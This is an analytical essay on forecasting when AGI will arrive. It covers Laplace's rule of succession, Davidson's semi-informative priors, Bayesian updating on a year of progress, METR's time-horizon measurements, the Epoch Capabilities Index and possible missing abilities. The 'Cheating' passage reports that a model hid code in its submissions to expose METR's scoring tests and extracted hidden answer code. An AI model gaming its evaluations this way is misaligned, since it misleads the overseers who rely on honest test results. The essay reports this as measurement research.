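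The size of the first year's step therefore matters less when growth is fast. Ng's two figures differ by a factor of two, but at 10% growth they are only six years apart. Raising *g* from 2% to 10% cuts the longer one by more than thirty years. Hanson's figure also falls sharply, from 380 years to 108 with growth of just 2% a year, if his twenty-year average is also the current speed.

We cannot estimate *g* from one year of progress, because a growth rate takes at least two accurate measurements of speed. If the speed is constant but each year's measurement could be off by 10% in either direction, two consecutive years could show anything from a fall of 18% to a rise of 22%, a range that includes almost every row of the table. Only a longer series of measurements can narrow that range.

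The formula also assumes that *g* stays the same throughout. By the end of the journey, the field is moving 1 + *gR* times as fast as today. For a journey of 99 units, that is about 11 times as fast with 10% growth and 35 times as fast if the speed doubles every two years. Someone who forecasts AGI in ten years on this basis has to believe that the field can reach 35 times today's speed before it runs short of money, data, electricity or ideas.

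Hanson's extrapolation has a similar problem, even though it assumes a constant rate of progress. His experts described two decades in which computing became much cheaper. Extending their rate for centuries assumes either that computing will keep getting cheaper all that time, which physical limits will eventually prevent, or that researchers can maintain the same pace without cheaper computing.

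### A forecast from the calendar alone

A forecaster can arrive at a figure like Ng's without any information about progress. Forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, a probability based on how often comparable things have happened, before they look at the details of the case. For something that has never happened, the simplest way to get a base rate is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

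Laplace asked how likely tomorrow's sunrise is to someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) under his *rule of succession*.

For AGI, each year of research can count as a trial. People usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures in 70 trials, and Laplace's rule of succession will give AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving in 2027. The chance of failing for another *k* years is 71/(71 + *k*), which falls to one half when *k* is 71, so the rule gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2097.

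When Ng wrote his letter, 66 full years had passed, and the same calculation gave even odds within 67 more, which is inside his range of "50 or 100 years". Someone who had never heard of GPT-4 could have reached that range from the elapsed time alone, so the figure by itself doesn't show that anyone learned it from a year of progress in LLMs.

Laplace's rule spreads its probability widely around the median. After 70 failures, it gives a one-in-four chance of AGI within 24 years and a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 213. The result also depends on when the trials begin. If we count failures through the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% when the trials start in 1956, 43% when they start in 2000, and 7% when they start in 1800.

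The most thorough attempt to improve on this rule is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to hire one. This definition leaves out physical work but adds a price condition that Ng's lacks. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and whose only news was a yearly update on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet, and he asks what that person should have believed by 2021.

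Laplace's rule would have this person start with absurd estimates, a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. With months instead of years as the trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. The rule doesn't account for the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed quickly. Davidson's shorter companion piece, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares this to assuming that a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for about one more. People should instead use what they know about how long buildings usually last.

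His main correction replaces Laplace's initial 50% with a much lower *first-trial probability*, 1/*m*. After *N* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *m*). Laplace's rule is the special case where *m* is 2.

To choose *m*, Davidson looked at how often comparable things had happened. He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but there was an atomic bomb by 1945. Because science has often reached such goals within decades, he thought AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first fifty years, which makes the first-trial probability at least 1/1000. He also considered technologies that transformed work and society, and counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions. After adjusting for how much faster technology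 advances today, he took this as a reason not to go above 1/100. He gave less weight to other scientific goals and famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300.

The choice of first-trial probability has a large effect on the median. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial a year, the chance of AGI after 70 failures reaches 50% in another 369 years, compared with 71 under Laplace's rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from the initial judgement that AGI would be hard, because the failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson therefore rejects the argument that AGI must still be distant because people have been failing to build it for so long. In his framework, the failures up to 2020 cannot by themselves justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%.

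A second correction raises the probabilities again. A year in which many more people work on AI should count for more than an ordinary year. Davidson took 4% a year as the typical growth in the number of researchers in a scientific field, and he counted each 4% increase in AI researchers as one trial. He estimated that their number was growing by 11% a year, which makes nearly three trials a year. Because he counts percentage increases, each additional researcher adds less to the count than the one before. He also tried counting each 20% increase in the computing used for the largest AI systems as a trial.

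| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year: AGI by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researchers: AGI by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing: AGI by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined: AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Combined: AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The combined central estimate also includes an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible. Even the high estimate puts the probability of AGI by 2100 below 50%.

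Ng's estimate is optimistic compared with these results. If 2072 was his median, he gave AGI a 50% chance by then, while Davidson's central estimate is 20% by 2100. Someone who starts from Davidson's base rate would need substantial evidence of progress to reach even Ng's supposedly cautious figure, though someone who starts from Laplace's rule wouldn't need any.

### Objections to Davidson's base rate

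The results of Davidson's framework depend mostly on the first-trial probability, which is also the easiest part to criticize. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explainer of the report, denied that research has any clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability of producing AGI. Davidson accepts that research isn't literally a series of independent attempts. He says the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability curve over years, and that another curve with the same assumptions about difficulty and growing effort would give similar results.

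He tested this with models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These models make early success much less likely, as they should. But after about fifty years, a ten-step model gives a chance of success in the next year within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

The number of problems left to solve changes the result a great deal. Davidson worked through a case where researchers have been trying to solve several independent problems since 1956, and the chance of solving each one follows Laplace's rule. With one problem unsolved in 2020, the chance of solving it is 20% by 2036 and 61% by 2120. With three unsolved, the chance of solving them all is 0.8% by 2036 and 22% by 2120. Independence is a strong assumption. If researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 problems, most people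 would become more hopeful about the last three, but in this model those successes don't change the odds. Still, the example shows why someone who believes AGI needs several separate discoveries can reasonably expect it much later than someone who believes it needs one.

Davidson deliberately leaves out how close current systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, though he acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. His 8% and 20% are starting points for someone who has not yet looked at any AI system.

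### How far one year should move a forecast

By Bayes' theorem, that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor equal to its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the evidence was equally likely under both, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the event was.

Davidson illustrates this with a red button whose behavior was decided by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound; if tails, 1%. Someone presses the button and hears nothing. Silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to about 17%. He treats rival base rates the same way. If a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100, the absence of AGI by 2020 would have reduced the weight on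 1/10 to 17%.

The same calculation works for a year like the one Ng described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a short timeline, with AGI within twenty years, and 80% to a long one of fifty to a hundred years. She thinks a wildly exciting year has a 60% chance if the short timeline is right and a 40% chance if the long one is. The gap is modest because a long timeline can include exciting years too.

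| What she sees (all numbers invented) | Chance if the timeline is short | Chance if it is long | Her probability of a short timeline afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dull year | 40% | 60% | 14% |
| One exciting year | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Four exciting years, treated as independent | 13% | 2.6% | 56% |
| Four exciting years in a single boom | 41% | 20% | 33% |

One exciting year raises her estimate from 20% to 27%, while a dull year would have lowered it to 14%. An exciting year gives her reason to shorten her timeline only if a dull one would have lengthened it.

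The third row multiplies the same ratio, 1.5, four times, and she ends up thinking the short timeline more likely than not. That would be right if each year were independent, like a new toss of the coin, but years of AI research affect one another. Excitement one year brings in money for larger models the next, and companies keep using the same technique until it stops working. Observers also tend to keep the same standards for what counts as exciting, so if they overrated the first year, they will probably overrate the others.

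The last row allows for this. Once a boom has begun, she thinks another exciting year has an 88% chance under the short timeline and an 80% chance under the long one, so each exciting year after the first multiplies her odds of a short timeline by only 1.1. After four exciting years, her probability of a short timeline is 33%, which is much closer to her probability after one year than after four independent years.

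Her median year is still in the long range after the boom. If she published only that median, it would look as though four years of progress had hardly changed her mind, even though her probability of AGI within twenty years had risen by about two-thirds.

Her estimate would change much more if she observed something far more likely on one timeline than on the other. Suppose she had written down in advance that a particular ability, such as learning a new job from a few weeks of experience, had a 50% chance of appearing within four years on the short timeline and a 5% chance on the long one. Seeing it would multiply her odds on the short timeline by ten, raising her probability from 20% to 71%. That is a larger increase than four exciting years produced, even when she treated them as independent. Not seeing it in that time would lower her probability to about 12%.

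Ng's letter contains no prediction of this kind, and "wildly exciting progress" is consistent with AGI being ten, fifty or a hundred years away. Distinguishing between these timelines requires evidence of how fast particular abilities are improving, or of whether abilities expected late in a long timeline have begun to appear.

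## How fast language models have improved since the claim

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurement of how fast an ability of LLMs is improving. It measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take a person. In March 2023, the best public model could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By spring 2026, the figure was at least two working days, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it.

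If that growth continued, and if long software tasks fairly represented everything people do with their minds, Ng's estimate of fifty to a hundred years would be far too long. Critics dispute both conditions.

### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It explains the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models:

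1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. The model, running in software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
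4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If a task takes a person *t* minutes and the model's horizon is *h* minutes, the chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a *b* of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

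The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks at the horizon, and the rate on individual tasks varies. On METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

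How long a task takes a person is a fairly good guide to how difficult it is for a model, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data on 228 tasks. But the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon falls in that range, so an early doubling of the horizon may not represent the same gain in ability as a later one.

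### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
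| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

METR (2026) published the first five values in January 2026, when it expanded its set of tasks. In March, it lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% to correct a statistical mistake. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Decoder reported the last value in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models.

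The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in about three years. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months on average. METR's own doubling times depend on where the trend line starts.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the enlarged set gives 131 days. The new tasks lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

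Other checks suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

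*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a separate set of machine-learning problems. It estimates a time horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4, seven times METR's value, and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's value. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

METR now has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. In January 2026 it had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, METR can't tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

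In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tests, including a contest to train a small language model and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

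### A broader index and a finished benchmark

METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long because weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%. To deal with this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, rate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The further a model's capability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. Results from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one show how the two difficulties compare, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if no single test suits both.

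Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

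The index has no point that marks human-level ability, so it can't show how much of Ng's journey is left. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 15 points means one every four months. These figures partly depend on METR's, because the conversion comes from models that METR measured, but they suggest that the pace of 2023 to 2025 continued into 2026.

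Language models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to solving almost all of it in 14 months. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. After finding many errors across FrontierMath, Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in this tier. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so it is no longer useful for measuring progress.

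The two scores are not on the same scale. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, since a model can't get credit for a problem whose official answer is wrong. But even on a benchmark without errors, scores would climb suddenly if the problems were all of similar difficulty. A steadily improving model would score almost nothing for years and then pass most of the problems in quick succession, so a score of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of the work remains.

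### Converting task length into years

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of finishing a self-contained project that would take a skilled person a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each | If the last row takes fifty years |
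|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months | 9 years |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months | 24 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months | 50 years |

A working-year horizon, counting from spring 2026, would arrive around the summer of 2028 if each doubling took four months, and around the spring of 2030 if each took seven. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects METR's trend to the same milestones and states that the resulting dates hold only if the trend continues.

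For the step to take fifty years, each doubling would have to take about seven years, 12 times as long as METR's slowest estimate. For it to take a hundred years, each doubling would have to take about 24 times as long as that estimate. Choosing a longer task, such as a project of five working years (10,000 hours), would add only 2.3 doublings, which take 9 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

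The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- the starting figure of 16 hours is about right
- the horizon will continue to double at something like its recent pace
- long tasks of this kind stand for general intelligence

The third assumption matters most. Almost all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR (2026) warns that most tasks that take people months involve working with others, and that different reasonable ways of extending the set of tasks could produce quite different trends. Ng could accept that a model will soon complete year-long programming projects and still expect AGI to be decades away, because his definition covers every intellectual task people can do or learn.

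### Objections that add months or years

Several objections amount to saying that the true horizon is shorter than METR's figure by some factor *k*. On an exponential trend, an error like that delays every milestone by a fixed amount,

*d* × log₂ *k*,

where *d* is the doubling time. An overestimate by a factor of ten sounds devastating, but it costs 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months each.

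#### Reliability

Most jobs require a success rate well above 50%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and Naam reads its chart as showing one of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a quarter of the model's 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon would have to double twice to reach the same length. A ratio of four means that *b* in METR's curve is about 1. If the curve kept that shape, the 99% horizon would be 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about 10 minutes for a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon.

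Nobody has verified that figure. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to measure that. So estimates of time horizons at high reliability depend on untested assumptions about why agents fail.

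METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. Users can also run a model again when they can recognize a bad result. Seven independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would include at least one success 99% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying doesn't always help.

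#### Cleaner tasks than real work

METR's human testers knew little about a project before they started, much like new hires. Someone who already knows the project can work faster, perhaps up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might take that person one hour. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring.

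Naam compares METR's trend with data on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI agents. He estimates that the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from the Epoch index and METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long.

This is the best evidence that the starting figure exaggerates what models can do in practice. But a 41-fold gap is only 5.4 doublings.

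#### Cheating

Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

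METR can count such runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the choice. If every model cheated equally often, the result would be another fixed delay. If newer models cheat more and METR misses some of it, the trend is too steep, which would be a more serious error. METR does have people review the runs that its automatic checks flag.

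| Objection | Horizon too long by a factor of | Delay at four months per doubling | Delay at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR mistimed the humans | 2.3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Success should be 80% | 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| People who know the project are faster | Up to 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Real work is messier | 33–41 | 20–21 months | 35–38 months |
| Success should be 99% | 99 | 27 months | 46 months |

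Some of these factors overlap, since the messiness of real work includes the context that METR's testers lacked. Combining the largest gap on real work with requiring 99% success gives a factor of about 4,000, or 12 doublings. Reaching a working-year horizon by that standard would take 19 doublings from today's 16 hours. That would take a little over six years if each doubling took four months, and eleven years if each took seven months. For it to take fifty years, each doubling would have to take more than two and a half years.

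### Objections that could add decades

Slower progress has a much larger effect than a lower starting point. If each doubling took 18 months instead of four, the 19 doublings would take 28 years.

Naam argues that progress on real work is indeed slower. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far less than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's results for longer tasks are more encouraging. iXBT reports that between March and the autumn, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

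These percentages allow a rough estimate of the doubling time. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so doubling a task's length halved the odds, as METR's curve predicts when *b* is 1. By autumn, the odds on the shorter tasks had risen to 0.85, almost three times as high. If the same curve still applied, the 50% horizon would also have almost tripled, doubling about every five months.

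Both findings could be correct. By autumn, moving from the shorter tasks to the longer ones reduced the odds of success by only 37%, so the curve had flattened. With a flatter curve, the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows more slowly. Misunderstood requests and broken tools might produce this pattern, because they cause failures even on brief tasks. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so neither trend is a clean measurement.

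The choice of field could matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%. The OpenAI agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of models, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered fields beyond METR's usual tasks, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed widely, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a thousand times shorter than today's best but grows at the same rate, it will reach today's best in about three and a half years if horizons double every four months, or six years if they double every seven. A field that improves much more slowly could take decades.

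There is good reason to expect such fields, because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and companies have deliberately sought gains. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, and that public descriptions made it easy to buy or create similar training material. METR's larger set of tasks reduces this problem, and the WeirdML series shows that the growth isn't confined to METR's tasks, but WeirdML also consists of programming problems.

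METR's November update included work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. A poor result in one year doesn't show how quickly judgement is improving, and there is no data series for judgement comparable to the one for software. If the horizon for such work were one hour today, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 33 years if it doubled every three years, or in a little over six years if it doubled every seven months.

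Software development shows another gap between doing tasks and producing results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. MIT Sloan described their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but speeds up nothing else. A release then takes 77% as long as before, so developers can release 30% more in the same time. If this explanation is right, the models really are much better at coding, but the rest of the work limits how much more developers can release.

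That remaining work includes deciding what users need, agreeing on a design and judging whether the product is good enough. If organizations simply haven't adapted yet, the gap affects how soon AI will change the economy, not when AGI will exist. If models can't do the remaining work, they fall short of Ng's definition, and faster coding won't bring AGI much closer.

The rate could also rise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, although the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

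However fast models improve, progress could stop at an ability that current methods can't produce. A year-long project depends on what people learn along the way from colleagues, failed attempts and changes of plan. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the ten-domain test, and notes or long inputs may not adequately replace such memories over thousands of hours. METR's reliable measurements end at 16 hours, about two days' work, so they provide little evidence about whether models can learn over a year.

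## Abilities that may need new discoveries

The strongest argument for the long timeline is that current methods may be unable to produce some ability AGI needs. Someone who accepts that every recent gain is real can still expect AGI to take fifty years or more if nobody knows what could produce that ability.

Many researchers think current AI approaches lack something needed for AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered the question, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% may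 come from far fewer than 475 people.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, often cites this result. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) describes it as three-quarters of AI experts doubting that scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. The question covered all current approaches, so the doubt is broader than Bouchard's summary. But it covered only scaling them up, so a respondent who thought AGI needed one more modest idea, and expected someone to have it within a year, should also have answered "unlikely". The result therefore supports the claim that something is missing, but it doesn't support any particular date for AGI.

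### Five proposed gaps

#### Continual learning

Continual learning means gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after training has ended. An LLM stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. A user who corrects the model therefore changes only the text of that conversation. Developers can train the weights further, but neural networks that learn new material this way tend to lose some of what they learned before.

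Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He considered this a major problem. He also thought models were too weak at using computers and at handling images and sound, and he expected all of this to take about a decade to fix.

The usual remedy in 2026 is to have a model write notes that software feeds back to it later. Notes work well for facts, such as how a client wants invoices laid out, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when a loaded truck will start to slide. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-domain score reflects the same gap.

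Ng has a related argument that doesn't depend on a missing discovery. He has written that improving an LLM is a more piecemeal process than most people realize, in which developers find a weakness, prepare data to address it and train the model again. If every skill needs this treatment, covering everything people can do might take decades of ordinary work. François Chollet, an AI researcher sceptical of LLMs, doubts that such repairs add up to general ability. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers, and that a repaired prompt can fail again after a small change in wording. Automation could weaken Ng's argument more than Chollet's, because if AI systems could find the weaknesses and prepare the data themselves, the decades of work might shrink to years.

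#### Learning from little data

People often learn a concept from one or two examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes each, watching them all without a break would take more than 18 years. LLMs also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Bouchard's definition of AGI excludes such systems because it requires an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person would.

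Ng's hypothetical AGI learns to drive a truck on unfamiliar terrain in tens of minutes, so a model that needs a million hours of practice doesn't meet his definition, even if it ends up driving perfectly. Practice time matters less under a definition based on economic value, because the developer only has to train the model once and can then copy it as often as it likes.

An LLM can also often learn a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. This ability has improved quickly, as the ARC-AGI results below show. The model loses what it learned when the session ends unless something saves it, so part of this gap is the continual-learning gap.

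#### Long-range planning

Planning a large project means breaking it into smaller and smaller tasks and revising the plan when something goes wrong. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that LLMs can do this only while a task resembles templates they have learned. He wrote that software agents fail once the code they are working on becomes complex enough. He expected bigger models to have more templates and therefore to fool people for longer, without getting much better at keeping a large project on track.

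Bouchard made a more testable claim in October 2025, that LLMs were "terrible at agentic tasks" and would not improve rapidly because there was no equivalent of the internet's text for training them to act. By the following spring, METR's time horizon for the best model had more than quadrupled. Ruthenis distrusted METR's tasks because they are tidier than most real projects, but the rapid improvement on them still counts against Bouchard's claim about speed.

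Ruthenis said he couldn't predict what would follow if AI solved mathematics, and that it might invalidate his other predictions. He thought longer chains of reasoning probably wouldn't achieve this. But he mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 and didn't consider the benchmark very difficult, so GPT-6 Astra's later success on it doesn't count as solving mathematics in his sense.

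#### Reliability

Bouchard requires an AGI to match human reliability, which on some tasks may be 99.999%. Karpathy told Patel that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, so going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. He said his team's self-driving software gained two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

At two years per nine, going from 90% to 99.999% would take eight years. METR's curve gives a faster rate. In its simplest form, where *b* is 1, each additional nine on a task of fixed length requires a time horizon ten times as long, which takes 13 months to reach if the horizon doubles every four months. Both rates are far too fast to put AGI fifty years away.

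Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the problem is more basic. An LLM produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* pieces stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 37% after 1,000 pieces and 0.005% after 10,000. The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent. But errors in reasoning models aren't always permanent, because these models can find and correct mistakes as they work. They now routinely write tens of thousands of words before giving a correct answer.

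#### Models of the physical world

LeCun's main argument is that text leaves out things nobody needs to write down, such as a small child's knowledge that an unsupported cup will fall and that a blanket can hide a toy. He thinks a system needs a *world model*, an internal means of predicting the results of its actions, before it can plan in the physical world. Predicting video one pixel at a time doesn't work well, because nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move. He proposes training networks to predict a simplified description of the next scene that omits such details.

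AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, the study of systems that act through a body, argues that even video is not enough, because a system that only watches learns which events occur together, while one that acts can test which event causes which. Yet the chapter finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level robots and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

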